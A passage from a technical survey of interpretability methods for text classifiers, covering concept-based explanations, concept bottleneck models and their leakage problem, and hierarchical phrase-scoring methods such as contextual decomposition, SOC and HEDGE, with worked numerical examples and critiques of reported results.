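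EDUCE's ones and zeros don't make the whole model transparent. Like an extractive generator, the network that picks the excerpts reads the entire text and could pass on a label it has already worked out, since ten ones and zeros are more than enough to encode 14 categories. The auxiliary loss makes a crude code harder, because the excerpts for each concept have to resemble one another, but it doesn't rule this out. (Models whose concepts have names from the start can hide information in a similar way, a problem known as leakage.)

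### Phrases from the training data

*SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses "concept" more loosely, for any phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree. One added layer scores each phrase of the input by how much the label's probability changes without it. Another retrieves, from all the phrases in the training data, those whose vectors are closest to that of the whole input. The model predicts the label from the ordinary text representation, so the phrases are not a bottleneck. Both layers also learn to predict the label, which raised the accuracy of the pretrained language model XLNet on film-review sentences from 93.4 to 94.6 per cent.

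The retrieved phrases can be hard to connect with the input. For a sentence that compares watching a film to the Iditarod, a multi-day sled race, SelfExplain retrieved "exploitation piece" and "heart attack". Rajagopal and colleagues call such phrases the most influential in the training data, but the method selects them by similarity, which doesn't show that they influenced the prediction.

In a FRESH-style test, a classifier given only the phrases SelfExplain retrieved was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for one given the full sentence. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases help to clarify the input. A simpler explanation is that SelfExplain's encoder, which is more accurate than the full-text classifier in that test, had already processed the sentence. If the encoder represents a sentence as negative, SelfExplain can retrieve typically negative phrases, which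 reveal its prediction to the classifier. With only the phrases SelfExplain scored within the input, accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the best older method.

SelfExplain did well in small studies with readers. Fourteen computer science students compared explanations for 50 sentences, and SelfExplain's had a 29 per cent advantage in understandability over those of the best alternative. In another test, three people predicted the model's output for 16 sentences, and seeing the explanations improved their performance by an average of 22 per cent.

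### Naming the concepts afterwards

EDUCE and ConRAT identify their concepts only by number, so a person has to read each concept's excerpts and decide what they have in common. This works well for some concepts. When EDUCE was trained on all five beer ratings at once, 97 per cent of the words it selected for one concept were about appearance, with excerpts such as "creamy tan head", and 92 per cent of those it selected for another came from passages about smell. The separate ratings for these aspects probably helped EDUCE, whereas ConRAT had to find its aspects from the overall rating alone.

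In film-review sentences, EDUCE's sentiment concepts largely matched the sentiment that people had marked for individual words, although the model was not given these marks. For three concepts that raised the scores of positive labels, most of the emotional words in the selected excerpts had been marked positive. A concept that raised the scores of negative labels mostly selected negative words.

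Other concepts don't match anything a person would name. Bouchacourt and Denoyer describe an AGNews concept with the excerpts "upcoming my prerogative video", "his ever-growing swimming" and "illegality of downloading" only as "less clearly defined". When they trained EDUCE to predict the rating for palate, some runs produced a concept for numbers, with excerpts such as "12 ounce bottle". That concept is consistent and easy to name, but bottle size is not a reason to like how a beer feels in the mouth. The concept could reflect a correlation in the data that a user would want to know about.

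A name can also fit most excerpts but mislead about the rest. Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret another AGNews concept as "corporations/petrol" because it responds to "oil prices" and "oil giant Sibneft", but it also responds to a fragment of the stock-market listing for Broadcom, a chip maker. Seeing only the label "petrol" beside a report on wireless technology could reasonably confuse a reader. Showing several excerpts next to the name reduces this risk but gives the reader more to read.

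Crowd workers had trouble recognising the concepts from a single passage. Antognini and Faltings showed them passages selected by ConRAT and four other models, and asked which aspect of the beer each passage described and whether the opinion was positive or negative. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. ConRAT did best, but no model got above 31.3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that people can easily identify both the aspect and the opinion from ConRAT's concepts. The task was harder than normal use in one respect, because the workers couldn't compare several passages for the same concept.

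Methods that look for concepts in a classifier after training have the same problem. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, collect the classifier's last-layer activations for many sentences in a matrix A and approximate it as

A ≈ U · Wᵀ

with no negative numbers in U or W. Each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each sentence expresses it. The method then varies the strength of each concept to measure its effect on the output, and removes words to find out which ones express it. The researchers chose names such as "boring/stupid movie" after looking at those words, and they acknowledge that the result "will not be identical depending on who is looking". They suggest using topic models to find a common theme automatically. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, start from the most important words of the input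 instead and map each to a latent concept that reflects its meaning in context.

Matching concepts to names can also inflate a method's scores. COCKATIEL reports an average F1 of 47.0 on four beer aspects, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT. Jourdan and colleagues obtained the 47.0 by searching the annotated reviews for the concept that best fitted each aspect, then scoring it on the same annotations. The two methods' settings also differ, since "20" is the number of concepts for COCKATIEL and the number of words in a passage for ConRAT.

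*RANCC* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2020) avoids the naming problem by giving each label exactly one concept. Its model groups rationales such as "very nice movie" and "enjoyed the movie" under "positive sentiment". Sun and colleagues accept this as a valid kind of concept, alongside finer ones that divide a label into parts. The concept takes its name from the label, so the name always fits, but a reader who already knows that the review was classified as positive learns nothing more from it and has to go back to the selected words to find out why.

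## Named concepts as an intermediate step before the prediction

A model can avoid the problem of naming concepts afterwards if its developers name them before training. In a concept bottleneck model, one component turns a text x into scores c for a list of named concepts, and a second, simple component computes the label y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020, using concepts that experts had defined. EDUCE has a similar structure, but its concepts start out as numbers with no names.

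Suppose a model for restaurant reviews has three concepts. Each scores +1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 if the review doesn't mention it. The second component gives food a weight of 1.2, service 0.9 and price 0.4. For a review that praises the food, complains about the service and doesn't mention the price, the score for "positive" is

1.2 · (+1) + 0.9 · (−1) + 0.4 · 0 = 0.3

The model classifies any review that scores above zero as positive, and this one is only just above. The three concept scores explain this prediction, while the weights are the same for every review and describe how the model treats reviews in general.

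### Correcting a score

A reader might notice that the complaint was about another restaurant and that the reviewer liked the service at this one. Changing the service score to +1 gives 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, a clearly positive result. Such a change, called an intervention, lets a person correct a prediction without retraining the model, or find out what the model would have predicted if the service had been good.

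An intervention also tests the explanation. If the concepts and weights fully determine the label, raising service from −1 to +1 must add exactly 1.8 to the score. A strict bottleneck always passes this test because it computes the label only from the concepts. The test is more useful for models that use concepts but also let other information affect the label directly.

In *CLMN* (Yang, 2025), the final classifier receives the concepts together with the ordinary representation of the text, so if someone corrects a concept, the classifier can ignore the correction and rely on the text. CLMN also learns logical rules over the concepts, but these rules produce a separate prediction, so they may not explain the final label. Yang expects that this separate prediction would perform badly by itself.

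Interventions of this kind test only the step from the scores to the label. They don't show whether the service score really measures service.

### Letting a language model find and score the concepts

Concept bottlenecks were slow to reach text partly because people had to score every training example on every concept. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) uses ChatGPT to reduce this work. Yang describes restaurant reviews that people had annotated for food, ambiance, service and noise. ChatGPT suggested more concepts, such as cleanliness and menu variety, and labelled further reviews as positive, negative or unknown on each concept. These labels contain errors, but ChatGPT is needed only to prepare the training data.

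Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, do without human concepts altogether. In their Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), each concept has a name, a description, a question to ask about the text, a set of allowed answers with criteria, and a number for each answer. The model builds its list in rounds:

1. It finds training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current linear layer predicts badly.
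2. A language model sees these texts and the existing concepts, and proposes a new concept that would tell the texts apart.
3. The language model rewrites the proposal if, for example, its question is ambiguous.
4. The linear layer trains again with the new concept, which stays only if the predictions improve by a set amount on a random part of the training data.

For example, one three-star review praises the food and atmosphere but complains about a limited menu, while a five-star review praises the food, atmosphere, and menu. If the only concepts are "atmosphere" and "food quality", both reviews score +1 on each, and no choice of weights can separate them. The search therefore adds "menu variety".

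Ludan and colleagues ran 30 rounds, so a model has at most 30 concepts. For each new text, the language model answers the question for each concept and quotes a passage to support its answer. A reader can check the score against the passage, which is harder with a score from an ordinary neural network.

TBM's drawback is that GPT-4 must give a separate answer for each concept in each text, so 30 concepts and 250 texts require 7,500 answers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these repeated queries limited TBM to about 250 texts per dataset. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) don't count TBM as a strict concept bottleneck because GPT-4 still detects the concepts when the model is in use. The label depends only on the concept scores, but a very large black box produces them.

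*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* proposes CB-LLM, a system that is cheaper because it uses ChatGPT only to suggest the concepts. A much smaller model turns texts and concepts into vectors and scores each text by its similarity to each concept. These scores train a layer of concept neurons, which feeds a linear classifier, so new texts need no ChatGPT queries. The design also extends to text generation. However, similarity is less precise than an answer to a question. For example, "The staff were never rude" may score high for the concept "rude staff" because it contains nearly the same words.

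Other systems simplify the concepts or the training. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses single adjectives as concepts to recognise hate speech and responses to it, on the grounds that both language models and people can judge such adjectives easily. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts labels directly from the similarity between texts and concepts, for tasks with too few examples to train a separate classifier.

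### When a list of concepts is complete

A model with too few concepts lacks information it needs, while one with hundreds gives explanations that readers can't take in. Bhan and colleagues call a list of concepts complete if it is the smallest one that covers the dataset and lets the bottleneck roughly match the original classifier's performance. Their method, CT-CBM, looks for such a list, starting from a classifier already trained on the task.

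A language model with nine billion parameters first notes the topics in each text. A clustering program groups similar topics, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities". Each group becomes a candidate concept with a score of

importance × identifiability

To calculate both factors, CT-CBM represents a concept as a direction inside the classifier, equal to the average vector of the texts with the concept minus the average vector of the texts without it. Importance measures how closely this direction matches the parts of the vector that influence the classifier's output. Identifiability measures how well the direction detects the concept. CT-CBM marks the concept as present in every text that scores above the median, then computes the F1 score of these marks against the language model's topic labels.

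The median is an odd choice because it always marks half of the texts. If a concept occurs in 5 per cent of texts, even a perfect ranking has a precision of only 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18, whereas a concept that occurs in half of the texts can reach an F1 of 1. A rare but decisive concept, such as food poisoning in restaurant reviews, would therefore need a very high importance score to be selected.

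CT-CBM begins with enough concepts to cover 99 per cent of the training texts and then adds more in rounds. In each round it trains two models, one that predicts from the concepts alone and one that also has a residual connection, which carries information the concepts don't capture. When the two models perform about equally well, CT-CBM stops adding concepts and discards the residual connection.

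Bhan and colleagues report that CT-CBM matches the accuracy of competing bottlenecks with fewer concepts and detects its concepts more accurately. A bottleneck can match the original classifier's accuracy while relying on different information. For example, a classifier that relies on restaurant names could be as accurate as a bottleneck that relies on food and service. As with FRESH, the explanations apply to the new model.

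### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 datasets, including sentiment, intent detection and inference between sentences. On average, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned DeBERTa and GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt, but worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It was strongest on sentiment and weaker on news and science. One likely reason is that the language model scored most sentiment concepts accurately but had more trouble with concepts for detecting fake news. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results give little indication of how TBM compares with current models.

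*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) predicts from admission notes whether patients in intensive care will survive. A language model proposes 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes, and a program merges duplicates and keeps the 50 questions with the highest total importance. The language model then answers these questions for every patient, and a smaller language model uses the answers to predict survival.

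The best version reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.882 when the same model was trained on the full notes. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived.) With questions and answers from a different language model, the figures were 0.860 and 0.889. Replacing a whole note with 50 answers therefore lowered the AUC only slightly. However, the last step is another neural network, so readers can see the answers but not how the network combines them. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* lists such non-linear final steps among the limitations of concept bottlenecks.

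### Concept layers inside a Transformer

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, take concepts from many layers of a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. In their version of RoBERTa, a small module at each of the 12 layers turns every token's vector into 56 concept values. A gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1, and a weighted average over the tokens gives 56 values for the layer, or 672 for the whole text. For each label, the model decides how much weight to give each layer, and a linear classifier does the rest. The contribution of one concept value to a label is

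layer weight × concept value × classifier weight

A layer weight of 0.5, a concept value of 2 and a classifier weight of 1.5 multiply to give a contribution of 1.5. The layer weights change from text to text, so no single table of concept weights holds for all predictions.

Even with the modules added, each Transformer layer passes its full vectors to the next, and only the final classifier is restricted to concepts. Training penalizes using many concepts at once and learning the same concept twice, but it uses no human concept labels. After training, two language models generate candidate names for the concepts from typical phrases, and a third selects between them.

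| Task | Measure | Ordinary model | Concept adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in short comments | macro F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 |
| News topics | accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Toxic comments | F1 | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Filling in a missing verb | accuracy | 52.7 | 50.8 |

Performance dropped only slightly when the labels were few and easy to separate. On the news topics, CB-LLM also came close to the ordinary model, scoring 94.5 per cent in a single run. The emotion task has 28 labels, and most of the loss on it came from rare ones. F1 fell by an average of 12.4 points for emotions with fewer than 100 test examples but by 2.9 points for the two most frequent. When Ranjbar and colleagues attached the modules to a RoBERTa already trained on the task and kept its weights fixed, macro F1 was 50.9.

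To check that the classifier uses the concepts, the researchers set the ten values that most supported a label to zero. The probability of an emotion fell by an average of 0.283, compared with 0.001 when they zeroed ten random values instead. For a report on Michael Phelps's Olympic gold medal, removing concepts such as "Sports" lowered the probability of the sports label from 0.946 to 0.161.

These drops are less impressive than they look, because the method removes the values that contribute most to the label. A control model without the concept penalties had an even larger drop on emotions, 0.371, though its values were less distinct from one another. On news topics, however, the gap between chosen and random values was much larger for the concept model (0.395) than for the control (0.049). Ranjbar and colleagues accept that the test shows only that the classifier relies on the values,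 not that each value has a clear meaning.

The names are a weak point. Automated auditors checked 300 names against the phrases behind them and accepted 65 per cent under the strict criteria. They rejected "Politics" for a concept whose typical phrases included "knee" and "Manchester United". Language models both proposed and checked the names, so a check by people would be useful.

The concept values can still be useful without good names. In the toxicity model, Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers for the concepts, plus a small correction for each label, to make the model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. When a program replaced one identity term with another, the average change in the toxicity score fell from 0.448 to 0.236. F1 on toxic comments fell by about one point, and the model got worse at recognising toxic comments that mention an identity group.

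### When a score contains more than its name

A score for "good food" should depend only on the food. But if the two components train together, the first can use the exact value of the score to pass on other information. Suppose it gives 0.99 to good food at a fair price and 0.90 to good food that is overpriced, and the second component computes

20 × food − 19

The first review scores 0.8 and counts as positive, while the second scores −1.0 and counts as negative. Both explanations include "good food" and omit price, although price decided the label. Researchers call this leakage. Bhan and colleagues, citing 2022 work by Havasi and colleagues, warn that it undermines both concept detection and the model's interpretability.

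Leakage also makes interventions misleading. If a person confirms that the food in the overpriced restaurant was good and sets its score to 1, the result changes from −1.0 to +1.0 and the label flips, even though the person agreed with the model about the food.

An incomplete list encourages leakage, because the training loss rewards the model for passing on information that the named concepts leave out. Leakage can then make the list look complete. A model that has only a food concept may perform as if it also had a price concept, so a search that stops once performance is good enough, like CT-CBM's, could stop too early.

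Ludan and colleagues use "leakage" for a different problem, in which a concept restates the task. They found that this happens occasionally. In their restaurant example, "customer recommendation" is one of the two most important concepts for predicting the star rating. Whether the reviewer recommends the restaurant is so close to the rating that a reader learns little from it.

A researcher can find this second kind by reading the list of concepts. To find hidden information in the scores, the researcher can round them to 0 or 1 and measure accuracy again. In the food example, both scores become 1 and both reviews count as positive. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, since the decimals may record a real difference between good and excellent food. The researcher can also replace the model's scores with correct human ones. If the label predictions get worse, the second component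 probably relied on something other than the named concepts.

Training the first component only on concept labels and then leaving it fixed can reduce leakage, because the component never learns from errors in the final label. TBM has a similar safeguard, since its language model isn't trained on the task and must choose from a few allowed answers. But the model still reads the whole review, and could score the service highly just because the reviewer sounds happy. The quoted passage helps a reader notice when this happens.

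A residual connection gives the extra information a separate route, so the model has less need to encode it in the concepts, but part of the prediction then has no explanation. Free-text answers are especially hard to control. ClinStructor aims to keep protected attributes such as gender out of predictions, but an answer about a patient's medical history could reveal gender by mentioning a pregnancy.

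Leakage weakens the claim that concept bottlenecks are faithful by design. The design guarantees that the label follows from the scores and weights, but not that each score contains only what its name describes, and readers rely on the names to interpret the scores. The guarantee for extractive rationales has a similar gap, since a generator can encode the label in which words it selects.

### Editing the review

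A researcher can also change the text and see how the model responds. CEBaB, a dataset that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, contains restaurant reviews together with versions that people edited to change what the review conveys about one aspect, such as service, while keeping the rest the same. For a model f, the effect of the change is

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

The edits are necessary because good food and good service tend to occur together. Suppose a classifier ignores service, but 80 per cent of the reviews that praise service also praise the food, compared with 30 per cent of those that criticise it. The classifier will give the first group higher scores on average, which makes service look important. Editing a review to change only what it says about service would leave its score unchanged.

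In a bottleneck model, editing the review tests the step from text to concepts, which an ordinary intervention skips by setting the concept scores directly. With the earlier weights, an edit that changes the service score from −1 to +1 should add 1.8 to the total. If the edit also raises the food score from 0.5 to 1, the total rises by 2.4, and the extra 0.6 comes from the food score responding to remarks about service. This is a sign of leakage, or at least of a badly measured concept.

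The test also works for explanations of black-box classifiers. An explanation method estimates the effect of the service concept, and the researcher compares the estimate with the effect of the edit:

error = |estimated effect − observed effect|

If a method estimates that an edit will change the classifier's output by 1.0 and the actual change is 0.4, the error is 0.6. This tests faithfulness because the estimate has to match the classifier's behaviour.

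The main limitation is that someone has to write the edits. A writer who replaces a rude waiter with a charming one may also make the whole review sound warmer, and the measured effect then includes the change in tone. Every concept also needs new edits, which is a problem for systems like TBM that generate their own concepts.

### Describing concepts in a model that already exists

Post hoc methods look for concepts in the activations of a trained model, which are the numbers its layers produce for a given text. TCAV, an early method, starts with a concept that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples. It finds the matching direction in the activations and measures how sensitive the output is to it. Newer methods start with a part of the model and ask a language model to describe it. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* describes the usual procedure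 for a single neuron:

1. A program collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "legal clauses".
3. Another language model receives only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
4. The researchers measure how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

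When Bills and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons (0.3 per cent) had a correlation of at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them well. Researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. These features tend to be easier to describe, but the survey cites 2025 results in which they did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a particular concept.

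A good correlation shows that the description fits the texts that activate a feature, but not what the feature does to the output. To test that, researchers activate the feature artificially and check whether the output changes as expected from the description. The survey finds that most automated measures still don't include such a test, and calls for more measures that do.

Post hoc descriptions have an advantage over bottlenecks because they apply to the original model and leave its accuracy unchanged. Someone auditing a classifier already in use can't learn its reasons from a bottleneck built to replace it. But a bottleneck with three concepts shows the reader everything used to predict the label, whereas a post hoc description covers one component out of thousands. If a feature described as "rude service" is active for a review, it may still have had no effect on the label. To find out,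 the auditor has to switch the feature off and run the review again.

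## How hierarchical explanations score words, phrases and their interactions

Take "never fails" again, this time with scores of −0.3 for "never", −0.6 for "fails" and +0.7 for the phrase. The feature interaction is

0.7 − (−0.9) = 1.6

A list of word scores can't show this number separately and can only divide it among the words. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, do this by averaging what each word adds over every order in which the words could be added. "Never" adds −0.3 if it is added first and 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3 if it is added second, so its value is +0.5. The same calculation gives "fails" +0.2. The two values add up to the correct total of 0.7, but "fails" now scores as mild praise, and a reader can't see that one word reversed the other.

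*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* includes a positive film review that BERT labels correctly because it combines "never" with "fails". A simpler network misses the combination and labels the review negative. An explanation tree can reveal this kind of error only if its phrase scores are accurate, and researchers disagree about how to compute them.

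### Splitting every layer in two

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition (CD) for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry forward a memory of the earlier words. For any chosen phrase, CD splits each vector h inside the network into two parts:

h = β + γ

β is what the phrase contributes by itself, and γ is everything that involves at least one other word.

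A linear layer is easy to split because it only multiplies its input by fixed weights V, so Vh = Vβ + Vγ. If V is 0.5, β is 1.2 and γ is −0.4, the output of 0.4 consists of 0.6 from the phrase and −0.2 from the rest. The gates are harder, because they multiply one part of the network by another. An LSTM updates its memory c with

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

where f_t is the forget gate (the share of the old memory to keep), g_t is new content, and i_t is the share of that content to add. Suppose that, for one unit of the network, the forget gate is 0.8, with 0.6 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. The old memory is 0.1, with 0.5 from the phrase and −0.4 from other words. CD multiplies out the brackets:

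(0.6 + 0.2) · (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.08
β = 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30
γ = 0.6 · (−0.4) + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.2 · (−0.4) = −0.22

Any product of a term from the phrase and a term from the other words is added to γ. A product of a term from "never" and a term from "fails" counts towards β when the phrase is "never fails", but towards γ when the phrase is only "fails". The score for "never fails" can therefore differ from the sum of its words' scores.

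Before it can multiply out the brackets, CD has to split the gate itself, and a gate passes its inputs through a curve that flattens at both ends. For the curve tanh and two inputs, the share of the phrase is

½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

Contextual decomposition (CD) averages the phrase's effect when it is added first and when it is added second, as Shapley values do. With up to four inputs, CD averages over all their orders. After the last word, it multiplies the final β, the part of the hidden state attributed to the phrase, by the classifier's output weights to get the phrase's score.

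Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on an LSTM that classified film-review sentences with 87.2 per cent accuracy. They used the word weights of a simple linear classifier as a standard. CD's word scores had a correlation of 0.76 with these weights, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for leave-one-out. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, CD's correlation was 0.52, slightly below the best older method's 0.56.

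CD's advantage was clearer for phrases. In "used to be my favorite", the older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, while CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The researchers also searched for reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive passages from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. CD scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a plain gradient method, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

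To study negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negation word and the negated part from the score of the whole phrase, as in the "never fails" calculation. The resulting interaction scores for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases such as "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. CD also gives each interaction a vector, and the vectors closest to the one for "not bad" included those for "never dull" and "never fails".

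These results are good evidence that the LSTM had learned something about negation, but weaker evidence that each score is right, because neither the linear classifier nor the human sentiment labels show how this LSTM treats the words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that CD only approximates a phrase's effect, since the words in a sequence interact in non-linear ways. Another source of error is how CD divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

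### Building the tree from words upwards

CD scores any phrase a person picks, but someone still has to decide which phrases belong in the tree. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), Singh, Murdoch and Yu let the interactions decide. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), works like this:

1. CD scores every single word, and the strongest words enter the tree.
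2. ACD forms new candidates by extending each group in the tree by one neighbouring word.
3. It computes the interaction within each candidate, then adds the candidate with the highest interaction and any others that come close to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it meets a stopping rule, which depends on the application.

In the film sentence, the candidates might include "story never", "never fails" and "fails to". "Never fails" has an interaction of 1.6 and would probably enter first. ACD would then try "story never fails" and "never fails to". The procedure would work with any method that can score a group of words, not just CD.

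*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which 11 people saw explanations of two image classifiers, one accurate and one with random weights, and had to say which was more accurate. ACD was the only method that helped people do better than chance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but it did about as well as the others on MNIST, a much simpler set of handwritten digits. Regions of a photograph are easier to grasp quickly than nested phrases, so the result may not apply to text.

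### Scores that don't depend on the neighbours

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) sets two requirements for the scores in a tree. Non-additivity requires that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. Context independence requires that a phrase's score stay the same when the words around it change. Measuring an interaction involves comparing a phrase's score with the scores of its parts, and this comparison makes sense only if each part's score excludes the influence of the other parts.

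Leave-one-out does not meet the second requirement. If a classifier labels "not interesting" as negative, deleting "interesting" makes the prediction less negative, so "interesting" gets a negative score. Because that score already includes the effect of "not", the tree cannot show that "not" reverses the sentiment of "interesting".

CD was meant to isolate the phrase, but its score also depends on the other words, because their contribution, γ, appears in the formula for splitting a nonlinear function such as tanh. Suppose the phrase's contribution, β, is 1. Its share after tanh is 0.76 if γ is 0, 0.48 if γ is −2, and 0.40 if γ is +2. ACD removes γ from this formula, but its scores still depend on γ because it divides each layer's constant term between β and γ in proportion to their size.

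Jin and colleagues remove the dependence by averaging over many contexts. Their simpler algorithm, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), keeps the phrase and asks a small language model for other words that could surround it. For each set of sampled words, it measures how far the classifier's score changes when padding replaces the phrase:

score(p) = average of [s(context with p) − s(context with padding)]

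For instance, replacing "never fails" with padding might lower the classifier's score by 0.9 in "The cast never fails to charm" and by 0.5 in "This show never fails us", giving the phrase an average score of 0.7. In the experiments, SOC drew 20 samples and replaced up to ten neighbouring words, which leaves little of a short sentence except the phrase. A second algorithm, SCD, applies the same averaging inside CD, wherever CD has to split a curve.

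The table gives correlations for film-review sentences. Word scores are again compared with a linear classifier, and phrase scores with the sentiment people assigned to the phrases. GradSHAP is additive, so its phrase scores are sums of word scores.

| Method | BERT: words | BERT: phrases | LSTM: words | LSTM: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace phrase with padding | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
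| Show phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling made a large difference for BERT, where CD and ACD did badly. The case for non-additivity is much weaker in these figures, because GradSHAP matched SCD on BERT's phrases without representing interactions. Most phrases in a review probably contain no reversal, so a method can score well on average even if it gets every reversal, such as "never fails", wrong.

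Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each made them want to trust the model. SOC ranked significantly above ACD and GradSHAP for BERT on film reviews. For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, SCD ranked significantly above CD. These rankings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The scores can also yield rules. The researchers merged words with ACD's procedure, stopped at a chosen score, and extracted "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for the relation "siblings". They also extracted "a [number] man" for a person's age and "kill the suspense" for a negative review.

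Context independence has a drawback, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge when they classify their scores as global explanations. The score for "never fails" describes the phrase's usual effect on the classifier. In "never fails to annoy", the phrase strengthens the criticism, but its score would still be positive if it were averaged over mostly positive contexts. The score may therefore mislead a reader who wants to know why the model classified this particular review as negative.

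### HEDGE cuts where words interact least

Chen and colleagues, who designed HEDGE, take the opposite view of context and argue that the interaction between two phrases depends closely on nearby words. The method therefore includes neighbouring segments when it measures an interaction. It divides a text of n words in n − 1 splits, each time cutting where the interaction between the two parts is weakest.

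For a possible cut between a left part and a right part, the interaction is

f(both) − f(left) − f(right) + f(neither)

where f is the probability of the predicted label when padding replaces everything else. Suppose HEDGE has reached the segment "never fails to surprise", which has a probability of 0.95, and padding alone gives 0.50. Without the neighbours, the three possible cuts compare like this:

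| Cut | Left alone | Right alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| never / fails to surprise | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| never fails / to surprise | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| never fails to / surprise | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

HEDGE cuts after "fails", where the interaction is lowest, so "never fails" stays together for at least one more level. To account for neighbouring segments, it repeats the calculation with different combinations of them present and takes a weighted average. Two neighbouring segments allow four combinations: neither, one, the other and both. Including more neighbours would make the result more accurate, but each one doubles the number of combinations.

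The method then scores each new segment by showing it to the classifier alone and measuring the margin of the predicted label over its closest rival:

score(segment) = f(predicted label) − f(best other label)

"Never fails" scores 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and "to surprise" scores 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14. Sun and colleagues consider HEDGE advantageous because it doesn't require a complicated derivation.

The published rule has a weakness that the example does not show. It splits text where the interaction is lowest, but the interaction can be far below zero when one word strongly reverses another. Suppose a favourable review contains "not good", and the probability of "positive" is 0.10 for "not good", 0.35 for "not", 0.85 for "good" and 0.50 for padding alone. The interaction is 0.10 − 0.35 − 0.85 + 0.50 = −0.60. HEDGE would therefore tend to cut between "not" and "good" early, and the tree would never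 show "not good" as a phrase. Using the absolute value of the interaction would avoid this.

Splitting text from the top down has an advantage over merging words from the bottom up. Chen and colleagues tried both with the same interaction scores. For the phrase "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up tree joined "waste" and "good" only at the very top, while HEDGE, the top-down method, kept "waste of good" together as a segment. They explain that the many small pieces at the bottom of a tree produce larger errors, which accumulate as the pieces merge.

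### What HEDGE's tests measured

Chen and colleagues explained predictions from three classifiers: an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes short runs of words. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted label after deleting the highest-scoring 20 per cent of words. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains full reviews.

| Method | SST: LSTM | SST: CNN | SST: BERT | IMDB: LSTM | IMDB: CNN | IMDB: BERT |
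|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

HEDGE ranked first in every column, and Chen and colleagues say that sampled Shapley values take 200 times as much computation. But the test used only the single-word scores from the bottom of each tree. It shows that the margin is a good way to score words, but the result doesn't depend on where HEDGE split the text. Leave-one-out also did better than HEDGE when the researchers deleted fewer words.

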